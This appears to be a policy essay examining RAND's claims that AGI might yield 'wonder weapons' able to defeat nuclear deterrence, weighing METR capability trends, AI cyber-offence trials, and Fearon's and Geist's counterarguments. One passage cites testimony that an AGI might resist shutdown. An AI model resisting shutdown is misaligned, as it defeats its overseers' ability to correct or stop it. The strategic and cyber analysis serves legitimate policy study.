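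Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought AI was unlikely to upset the nuclear balance by 2040 because the technical problems were so hard. "Alarmists" thought AI could make existing forces vulnerable, or could frighten a government into striking first even if the AI barely worked. "Subversionists" cared most about how easily an enemy could trick the AI. Such tricks could be reassuring if they hid a state's missiles, but dangerous if they hid an attack.

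The participants agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040, but it is unclear how much weight their agreement deserves. RAND chose whom to invite, and Geist and Lohn suspected that the Complacents were under-represented, because the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their profession. The workshops also did not test anything. The most solid part of the study is its model of mobile launchers, which mainly shows how hard they would still be to target with good AI.

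History offers some support for both sides. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. So the ambition is old, and better technology might eventually fulfil it. But states respond when they think their deterrent is in danger. In November 2015, Russian television lingered on a briefing slide showing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge thermonuclear warhead. Geist and Lohn read the drone as Russia's attempt to ensure it could retaliate despite American missile defences and improved targeting.

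The study is now dated in one important respect, because it concentrated on AI that would still be worse than humans at some things. Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside as having "only limited relevance" to nuclear warfare, reasoning that it would either save humanity or destroy it, and that nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case. Eight years later, RAND's AGI researchers focus on the more capable systems that the study set aside. Progress has also been faster than the workshops' horizon might suggest. Geist and Lohn mentioned that DeepMind was trying to build an AI that could play the strategy game *StarCraft*, and by October 2019 DeepMind had one that ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players. But this progress does not shorten a missile's flight time, and we can't tell from the 2018 study whether AGI would find another way around that problem.

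### Mueller's list

Mueller came closer to the nuclear question in a July 2025 RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. He listed four things that advocates of AGI have argued it could give a state: offensive military and cyber power that other states can't protect themselves against; strategic defences that provide "invulnerability against enemy attack, particularly a large-scale nuclear strike"; explosive economic growth; and tools for controlling information that could "reprogram" an enemy's political system.

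A state that was invulnerable to nuclear attack could no longer be deterred by nuclear weapons, at least if its protection covered every means of delivery. Unlike a disarming strike, this protection would leave the enemy's weapons intact but stop them from getting through. The two could also be combined, and neither would then need to be as effective. In the earlier example, a strike with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers had about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. With a defence that independently stops nine out of ten surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises to about 78 percent. Without the strike, the same defence would let about five of the 50 missiles through.

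Mueller calls these capabilities hypothetical, though, and attributes the claims about them to other people. He repeats the list in a footnote to his chapter in Kreps and colleagues to explain why a government might attack a rival's AI programme. That explanation holds even if the capabilities aren't real, as long as leaders believe in them. The list shouldn't be quoted as RAND's forecast of what AGI will do, because Mueller describes the belief without endorsing it.

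### Does RAND have one position?

Mitre's testimony includes a note that its opinions are his alone, but it can easily be read as RAND's position. After asking what the government would do about an AI equivalent to a million excellent programmers, he told senators, "At RAND, we are planning for it." RAND has decided to study AGI, but its researchers are free to disagree about what AGI will do.

RAND researchers disagree, or at least differ greatly in emphasis. Geist, who helped write the 2018 sentence about a winnable nuclear war, argued in a 2023 book that AI is unlikely to make a splendid first strike possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as the cause of a dangerous race, whereas Mitre and Predd had presented such an advantage as something the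 United States should be ready to seize. Geist and Predd have since written *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) with three others, aiming to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies.

Mitre and Predd were also among the five editors who commissioned Fearon's chapter, which argues the opposite view, that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. In their joint introduction, the editors called the chapter "a powerful work of strategic sobriety" and summarised its argument without disputing it. They did not adopt it either, writing "even if Fearon is right" in their conclusion. They added that the papers in the volume don't offer "single, unified predictions". In a post launching a newsletter on RAND's AGI work, Mitre and Predd described that work as "fueled by debate and disagreement".

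RAND as an institution has a position on whether AGI deserves serious study, but no settled one on whether it could defeat nuclear deterrence. In 2018, Geist and Lohn raised the possibility that AI could do so, as an extreme case. Mueller reported in 2025 that other people believe something similar. Mitre told the Senate about a weapon that would leave the enemy's nuclear forces in place.

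## What evidence did RAND offer, and how does it look now?

Mitre gave the Senate no source for the claim that AGI might produce a wonder weapon. Of the six footnotes in his written testimony, two are standard notices about his opinions and about RAND, one says that he drew the testimony from his paper with Predd, and three cite outside work on other points.

Mitre supported his remark that the pace of AGI is "hotly debated" by citing "The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date", an October 2024 article in *The Atlantic*. In it, the journalist Matteo Wong was sceptical of technology executives who put dates on the arrival of superintelligence. The article is good evidence that people disagree. Mitre cited no source for his next sentence, which said that AGI is plausible enough to plan for, although that claim matters much more to his argument.

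On military effects, he cited *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later edited work by Kreps and colleagues with Mitre and Predd. The book supports his remark that adoption is important, but that remark was about systemic shifts rather than wonder weapons.

The last outside source is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee. Mitre cited it for the possibility that an AGI would resist shutdown, which is part of the problem of artificial entities. He cited no source for the splendid first cyber strike, or for the claim that a million AI programmers could disrupt the balance between offence and defence in cyberspace.

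The testimony is three pages long, which leaves little room for evidence, and nobody can test a weapon that doesn't exist. The February paper is longer, but its comparison with fission doesn't supply the missing evidence, since its point is that no comparable path from AI to a weapon is visible yet.

### Aircraft carriers and the value of being first

Horowitz asks why some militaries benefit from an innovation that others invented. His answer depends on how much the innovation costs, especially per ship, aircraft or bomb, and how much a military has to change its training, its promotions and its idea of what it is for. A rich military may be able to afford the innovation but fail to make those changes.

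The aircraft carrier is one of his cases. Britain completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, in September 1918, and for a few years led the world in naval aviation. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next two decades, and many admirals saw aircraft mainly as scouts and helpers for battleships. The American and Japanese navies kept their own aviators, experimented in large exercises and learned to use several carriers together. British biplanes crippled Italian battleships at Taranto in 1940, but the Royal Navy could not have launched an attack like Japan's on Pearl Harbor a year later, which used about 350 aircraft from six carriers.

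Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, such as electricity, is the one that spreads it widely, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied the idea to armed forces, again with electricity as a model, and expect AI's military effects to be broad and slow to arrive.

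If AGI resembles electricity or the aircraft carrier, inventing it first may bring little advantage, and the balance of power will depend on which military reorganises best. This counts against wonder weapons and in favour of RAND's second problem, systemic shifts. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security uses the marine chronometer and the telegraph to show how advantages erode as a technology spreads.

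The atomic bomb is the awkward case for this argument because it shows that a weapon can have an effect almost at once if it fits existing forces. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. The air force already had long-range bombers and crews trained to fly them, so it needed to change very little.

A cyber weapon might fit existing forces too, but its lead might not last, judging by Horowitz's two factors, how hard a weapon is to use and how expensive it is to build. The atomic bomb was easy to use but extremely expensive to build, and the expense helped keep other countries from building one for four years. If a cyber weapon were easy to use and cheap to copy, anyone who stole or reinvented it could quickly use it too. A lasting lead would require something else to keep rivals from getting it, such as secrecy or the cost of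 training the model.

### Has AI progress been sudden?

Mitre and Predd's scenario requires AGI to emerge suddenly, and the best public data on the speed of progress come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold every year.

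The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 27-hour estimate, that would give a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

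Growth this fast is alarming but not necessarily sudden, because people can forecast a steady exponential. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for a model released two and a half months before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure is close to her original guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks since her forecast, but it suggests that a careful forecaster with public data could have roughly predicted the growth.

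Data from OpenAI look more like a jump. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The computer scientist Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, disagreed with those who thought AI was nearing its limits and took the data as proof that pretraining had not reached a plateau.

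A less dramatic explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, it then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and trained larger models in quick succession. The record fits this fairly well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining although they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units distorted the comparison. He adds that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

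Loss is in any case a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. METR's researchers have since proposed a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use a long output.

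Mathematics has had something closer to a breakthrough. An AI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and gw guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in quick succession to pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. The mathematical results make it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI could suddenly find something human experts had missed for decades.

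They don't transfer equally to every kind of weapon. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Breaking into a computer is similarly easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Designing new tests of AI is harder to check, and when METR asked models to do it, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A campaign plan for the Pacific has the same problem, since nobody can run the war repeatedly to see which plan wins. So if AGI suddenly produces a wonder weapon, the cyber example is the most likely of Mitre and Predd's four.

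Gradual progress might also seem sudden to a government outside the laboratory. METR's staff examined internal evidence at Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR as finding that most of the increase was probably due to AI helping with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. A ministry in Beijing, or an office in the Pentagon without access to the company, would see much less than METR did.

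Faster progress also doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks, though a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. The first of RAND's assumptions therefore looks considerably stronger than it did in February 2025, but the strongest evidence concerns AI research rather than weapons development.

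### How good is AI at attacking computers?

In September 2025, six months after Mitre's testimony, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) judged that AI systems showed only "nascent capabilities" to carry out complex cyber operations by themselves. Between that month and January 2026, RAND ran a controlled trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compares those who had help from AI with those who did not.

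AI made no statistically significant difference in the "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden piece of data. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder exercises, despite having eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025.

RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cyber expertise, and intervened mainly when a process froze (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). In one case, a model saved time by building on a break-in that a different model had begun.

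Two months after that report, the consultancy Booz Allen announced that a leading model could carry out every stage of an attack on a real network without human help. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming customers, but the company's report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), points in the same direction as RAND's results. In less than a year, AI had gone from showing early ability to running whole attacks.

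Sperisen and colleagues point out that in such exercises nobody notices the intruder, disconnects the vulnerable computer or changes the passwords. They cite work by the UK institute on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. That work suggests that even large practice networks without active defenders may soon be too easy to be useful.

Defenders are getting better tools as well. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The aim was to do both at "machine speed", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, though that article's headline claim is out of date. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired most of them. The contest shows that much of the same skill is useful to both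 attackers and defenders.

It is unclear whether AI helps cyber offence or defence more, partly because scholars had not agreed on which had the advantage before AI, although most lean towards offence, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also refers to a lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity in general, so a country could have a large cyber advantage without being able to tell.

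The new results support the part of Mitre's example in which an AI finds and exploits holes in cyberdefences, but they give little support to the rest. Success against a known, passive target is almost no evidence that an attacker could also disable hidden means of retaliation. Anyone who can install Claude Code can also do, at a low price, something that defeated skilled people the year before. That looks more like RAND's third problem, empowered nonexperts, than a monopoly for the first mover.

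### Have militaries adopted AI quickly?

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. By one measure this is extremely rapid adoption, but a logistics officer who uses a chatbot to draft a memo has not changed how the army fights. Similarly, a navy that put a few aircraft on a ship in 1920 had not yet developed carrier warfare.

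RAND's own study of how AI might change war suggests that the deeper changes would be demanding. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and his colleagues (2026) examine much the same contests that Mitre had called building blocks of military competition, and add cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it). A military that has spent decades buying small numbers of superb aircraft would have to buy, train and promote differently. The researchers call their assessment preliminary.

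Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, has called for "vastly more effort on quickly assimilating" today's AI, which suggests that the Pentagon is not yet doing it well. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he urges the government not to delay this work while waiting for an uncertain future. Horowitz, whose book Mitre cited, has long been optimistic about AI in defence. But in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview that discussed the idea of AGI as a new Manhattan Project, he said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about how frontier AI would shape national power.

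Rapid adoption is still the weakest of the three assumptions for drones and campaign planning. Adoption is less of an obstacle for cyberattacks, although even existing cyber units would need legal authority and some confidence that a new tool would hit only its intended targets.

### How close are the million programmers?

A good part of Mitre's thought experiment about a million top programmers has come true. Kinniment and colleagues report that the best models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Software is easy to copy, so a company with one such model can run as many copies as it has chips for.

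The number of AI agents that can run at once depends mostly on money and hardware. Suppose one agent costs $5 an hour to run. A million would cost $5 million an hour, or about $44 billion a year if they never stopped. A large technology company or a government could pay that rate for a few weeks.

The quality of the model's work is harder to establish. A top programmer can work for months on a badly defined project and notice when the goal is wrong. A 27-hour time horizon means the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about three and a half working days. A million copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistakes, while a million people with different training would catch some of each other's. This may matter less for finding software flaws, since the attacker needs only one agent to succeed.

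Experience with AI at work points the same way. AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down, but newer ones speed them up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In July, METR (2026) cited two sets of self-reports. People estimated that AI made them about twice as productive in one set and about four times as productive in the other. METR urged great caution about both because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

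Anthropic is perhaps the best test, since it has unlimited access to its own models and every reason to use them. If its models were worth a million excellent programmers, one might expect its progress to have more than doubled in speed. Perhaps they are, but the company lacks the chips to run all their experiments. In that case, a military with a million AI programmers might run into similar limits, such as too few test networks or too little intelligence about enemy systems.

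On balance, AI now has the skill in Mitre's thought experiment for well-defined programming tasks, and anyone with enough money could run it in the quantity he described. It does not match a million of the world's best programmers on long, open-ended projects. His question was reasonable in March 2025 and is more pressing now, although he gave the senators no evidence to support it.

### What a feasibility study would need

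Evidence that AI is getting better at hacking can't show that a decisive cyber weapon is possible. To assess feasibility, analysts would first have to name the enemy and define what the weapon must achieve and what would count as failure. Disabling Chinese cyber units for a week during a war over Taiwan is a very different goal from preventing any cyber retaliation for a year.

Such a study would then list everything the weapon had to defeat and estimate what intelligence agencies had missed. It would test the attack on a realistic network with skilled defenders who also had AI, then repeat the test with defenders who expected the attack. The results would need to account for attacks that fail together. If one enemy administrator notices something odd and orders every unit offline, dozens of attacks that looked independent fail at once.

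The study would also have to estimate how long the weapon would keep working. Suppose the attack relies on 40 separate software flaws, and each has a 2 percent chance of being repaired each month. After six months, the chance that all 40 still work is less than 1 percent. Even if the monthly chance of repair is half a percent, that chance is 30 percent. The attacker would need an AI that continually found replacements, and would have to test each one without alerting the enemy.

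Lastly, the authors would have to estimate how soon a rival could copy the weapon, how long the military would take to learn to use it, and what the enemy would do if the attack only partly worked. A range of probabilities would be more useful to a senator than the word "might", especially if the authors said what new evidence would change it. Ordinary AI benchmarks can't provide these estimates. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January on a discussion whose participants considered such benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk.

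RAND does not appear to have published a study like this for any of the four weapons, though it may have done classified work for the government. Its 2018 model of attacks on mobile launchers includes some of what such a study would need, but it covers only one part of a nuclear strike and long predates the AGI paper. A 2025 working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, which Fearon cites in Kreps and colleagues, instead offers a preliminary framework for identifying what even superintelligent computers can't do. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) calls the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled cyber operations unknown and offers officials a way to make decisions despite that uncertainty.

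RAND has done more direct work on its third problem. Besides the trial with 157 participants, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) examined existing models and concluded that they could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Researchers can test how much a chatbot helps a novice, but to test a wonder weapon they would first have to build much of it, or at least a convincing model of it and of the enemy. Mitre was still asking the government to look for possible pathways to such a weapon.

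## Could AGI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to disarm a nuclear-armed state that looks after its forces. He responds directly to Mitre and Predd's list in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI could cancel the protection nuclear weapons give only if it enabled either a strike that disarmed a nuclear opponent or a near-perfect defence against its retaliation. He thinks both are very unlikely, so he opposes arms racing and pre-emptive attacks.

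He makes an exception for mind control. If AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. One side supposes that AGI takes over a country's nuclear command system, and the other replies that the country could isolate the system from outside networks. The first side then supposes a perfect missile shield, and the other replies that the country could smuggle in small bombs the way traffickers smuggle drugs. The first side then supposes that AGI detects every smuggler. Neither side can lose if it can keep adding assumptions, so Fearon prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

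### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

To disarm a country with a full nuclear force, an attacker would have to destroy several submarines at nearly the same time, along with moving launchers, bombers that may be in the air and warheads in deep or hidden stores. AGI might interpret the sensor data very well, but Fearon points out that the attack would still need a huge amount of hardware to work as intended, and people to do any jobs that hadn't been automated. Automating those jobs would add more machines and software that could fail.

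He contrasts this with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but operates every day, so its managers can learn from small failures, whereas a disarming strike happens only once. To be 95 percent sure that a step fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. A navy can test its torpedoes that often, at some expense, but it can't practise on the enemy's submarines.

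Malicious code is also hard to test, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Trying it on a real nuclear command network might look like the start of an attack. The attacker would have to build a replica instead, and the replica could be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

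An AGI could catch many mistakes in an attack plan by running millions of simulations, but these would not reveal a backup radio that the attacker had never heard of. Even if an AI correctly located all of China's nuclear weapons, its answer would be hard to trust. Lalwani asks what a US president would do if told that an AI knew these locations with complete certainty.

Fearon's argument therefore mainly shows that an attacker would have little reason to believe the strike would work. That doubt should deter most governments, but the argument doesn't rule out a successful strike.

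### What the defender can do

Fearon's other main argument is that the target would adapt. It could build decoys, choose routes at random and isolate its networks more thoroughly. If AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow. Fearon credits this idea to his colleague Andrew Lim.

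To protect launch orders, he suggests combining strong encryption with random code tables printed on paper. In the purest version, the one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a secret random key as long as the message and use it only once. An eavesdropper who tries every key will produce every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real, so no computer can break the code, however intelligent. But the pad protects only the content of the order, and an enemy can still stop it from arriving by jamming the radio.

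British submarine commanders carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate, so an attacker that prevented the government from giving orders could still face retaliation.

Near-perfect missile defence looks even harder. A missile from Russia or China reaches the United States in about half an hour, and the defence would have to detect it, predict its path and hit it while perhaps hundreds of others were arriving. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and that crews can load a missile's instructions before launch, so the defender has no radio link to hijack.

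An attacker with a perfect shield would still have to worry about underwater vehicles released near its ports, or bombs already hidden in its cities. Fearon may make hiding bombs sound easier than it is. A government would have to trust agents to guard a bomb in a foreign city for years, and if the other side found it, the discovery might start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. Hidden bombs are a poor substitute for submarines, though they are a plausible last resort for a state that sees its deterrent disappearing.

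### The arithmetic of 200 targets

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear targets, including silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82 percent. For a 99 percent chance of complete success, the chance of failure at each target could be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

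The success rate per target also combines several steps. If finding, tracking and hitting a launcher each work 99 percent of the time, the rate per launcher is about 97 percent, and the chance of destroying all 200 falls to about a quarter of 1 percent. The attacker also won't know the true rate. Planners who thought rates of 99 and 99.9 percent per launcher were equally likely would put the chance of complete success at about 48 percent.

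All of this assumes that each target survives or fails independently. If all 200 launchers ran the same faulty software, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of exploiting the fault, the chance of stopping all of them would be 99 percent instead of 13 percent.

Disabling NC3 could have a similar effect. Suppose a cyberattack has a 60 percent chance of blocking all launch orders for several hours. If it worked, the attacker could use those hours to look for surviving weapons and strike them again. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each target in each round, a target would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving both rounds, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be 98 percent. The overall chance is about 64 percent, including the cases in which the cyberattack fails and assuming that its failure gives no warning.

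Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and he too says their main benefit is buying time. Nuclear states try to avoid relying on any one component whose failure would stop every weapon at once. The American command network has more than 150 different systems, and some countries bury command bunkers about 700 metres deep. Using different software and radio frequencies for different links also makes one flaw less likely to disable them all.

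The attacks could also all fail for the same reason. A single error in the attacker's targeting software could spoil all 200. If there were a 10 percent chance that the enemy would discover the plan and fire first, the chance of success could not exceed 90 percent, even with perfect weapons.

### Does computer science rule it out?

Geist makes a bolder claim than Fearon. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the new century it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That quarter-century has passed, and militaries still can't do this. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's (2025) review of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that Geist sees such disappointments as a consequence of theoretical computer science rather than a sign of immature technology.

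Geist argues in part that information can be unreliable, because a sensor may be faulty or an enemy may have planted a false report. To decide which data to discount, a planner needs a theory that the data can't supply. If a decoy gives off exactly the same heat, radar and radio signals as a real launcher, no amount of computing can tell them apart. The attacker could hit both, but would need many more warheads. In RAND's model of mobile launchers, attacking 50 launchers took 150 large warheads at a ten-minute flight time. With four perfect decoys for each launcher, the attacker would need 750.

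The rest of his argument is about computational complexity, or how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Suppose two satellites each report 20 vehicles, and an analyst wants to know which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the two lists. A third satellite that also reports 20 vehicles squares that number. A fast method exists for finding the best match between two lists, but the general problem with three or more is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

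That term comes from a famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem that quickly.

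Neither Fearon nor Lin says which assumption Geist relies on. If his claim of intractability rests on NP-hardness, as such claims about data fusion usually do, it assumes that P and NP differ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which holds that solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of that hypothesis, with a proof checked by computer. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026).

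P versus NP remains open, so ordinary NP-hardness results still hold despite the refutation. But the refutation weakens the inference from "NP-hard" to "would take a billion years". A problem with 1,000 variables would take a 302-digit number of steps if the steps grew as 2 to the power of the number of variables, but only about 3 billion if they grew as 2 to the power of its *square root*. An ordinary computer can finish 3 billion steps in seconds. Other growth rates slower than exponential could still mean tens of thousands of years on a supercomputer. All of these rates are compatible with P and NP being different. Translating a sensor problem into 3-SAT can also make it so much bigger that the faster method doesn't help.

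Very large cases would remain infeasible even at the optimistic square-root rate. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* considers whether the intractability of such problems should count as a principle of physics. In its concrete form, the principle is that no physical procedure can decide, in general, whether a network of 100 million points contains a group of 10 million that are all connected to one another, even in 10 to the power of 80 seconds. At the square-root rate, the task would still take a number of steps with about 3,000 digits. But a country's nuclear force has only hundreds of targets, far fewer than the 100 million points in this example.

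The better objection to Geist is that these results concern the hardest cases. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses complexity theory to argue for limits on superhuman AI, but concedes that much of AI uses shortcuts to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case but solvable in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical implications for the limits of AI.

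Missile defence is hard for reasons other than the calculation of which interceptors to fire at which warheads. This assignment problem is NP-complete, which is why the blogger smu160 calls it "fundamentally intractable" in *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*. But in 2007 the operations researcher Ravindra Ahuja and three colleagues reported finding almost optimal assignments for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

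Lin accepts that battlefield awareness might work well in average cases, and that an approximate answer can be far easier to compute than the best one. This largely answers Geist for most military purposes. It is a weaker answer for a disarming strike, because finding 95 percent of a country's launchers, though an excellent approximation, would still leave the country able to retaliate. Unlike a delivery company's route planner, the AI would also face an enemy that can make the problem harder by arranging decoys to confuse it.

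Geist calls systems built for this purpose fog-of-war machines, the same term Mitre and Predd used for one of their wonder weapons. According to Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist expects the techniques that might find a hidden submarine to also be the most powerful tools for hiding one. Lin adds that defenders usually know their own forces better than an attacker does, so they can test countermeasures against a simulated attack in a way the attacker can't match.

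Fearon describes Geist's conclusion in one footnote as being that we can be certain AGI won't solve the problem, and in another as being that the problem "may be" intractable, even for quantum computers. The second wording is easier to defend. A good deception can leave the attacker without the information it needs, and this would be true even if P equalled NP. Complexity theory adds some reason to doubt that AGI could solve the problem, but doesn't guarantee that it couldn't.

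Geist and Moon's 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, extends the search for limits from computational complexity to physics. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not change physical limits. Sound, for example, takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres through seawater. By the time a submarine's noise reaches a microphone that far away, a submarine moving at 20 knots will have travelled almost 7 kilometres. A more capable computer can better predict the submarine's course, but it can't make the sound arrive sooner.

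### Could faster research make the oceans transparent?

*AI and ISR*, a forum essay on AI and surveillance, argues that AI threatens deterrence because it is very good at finding things, including those deliberately hidden. Submarines are the most important test. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that two nuclear-armed ones, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

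In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, that rate would produce a century of ordinary progress. The US Navy plans to buy twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners would have expected at that submarine's retirement.

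This seriously challenges Fearon's optimism about countermeasures. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. If the relevant research went ten times faster, 20 years of it would take two, and no navy can replace its submarines in two years.

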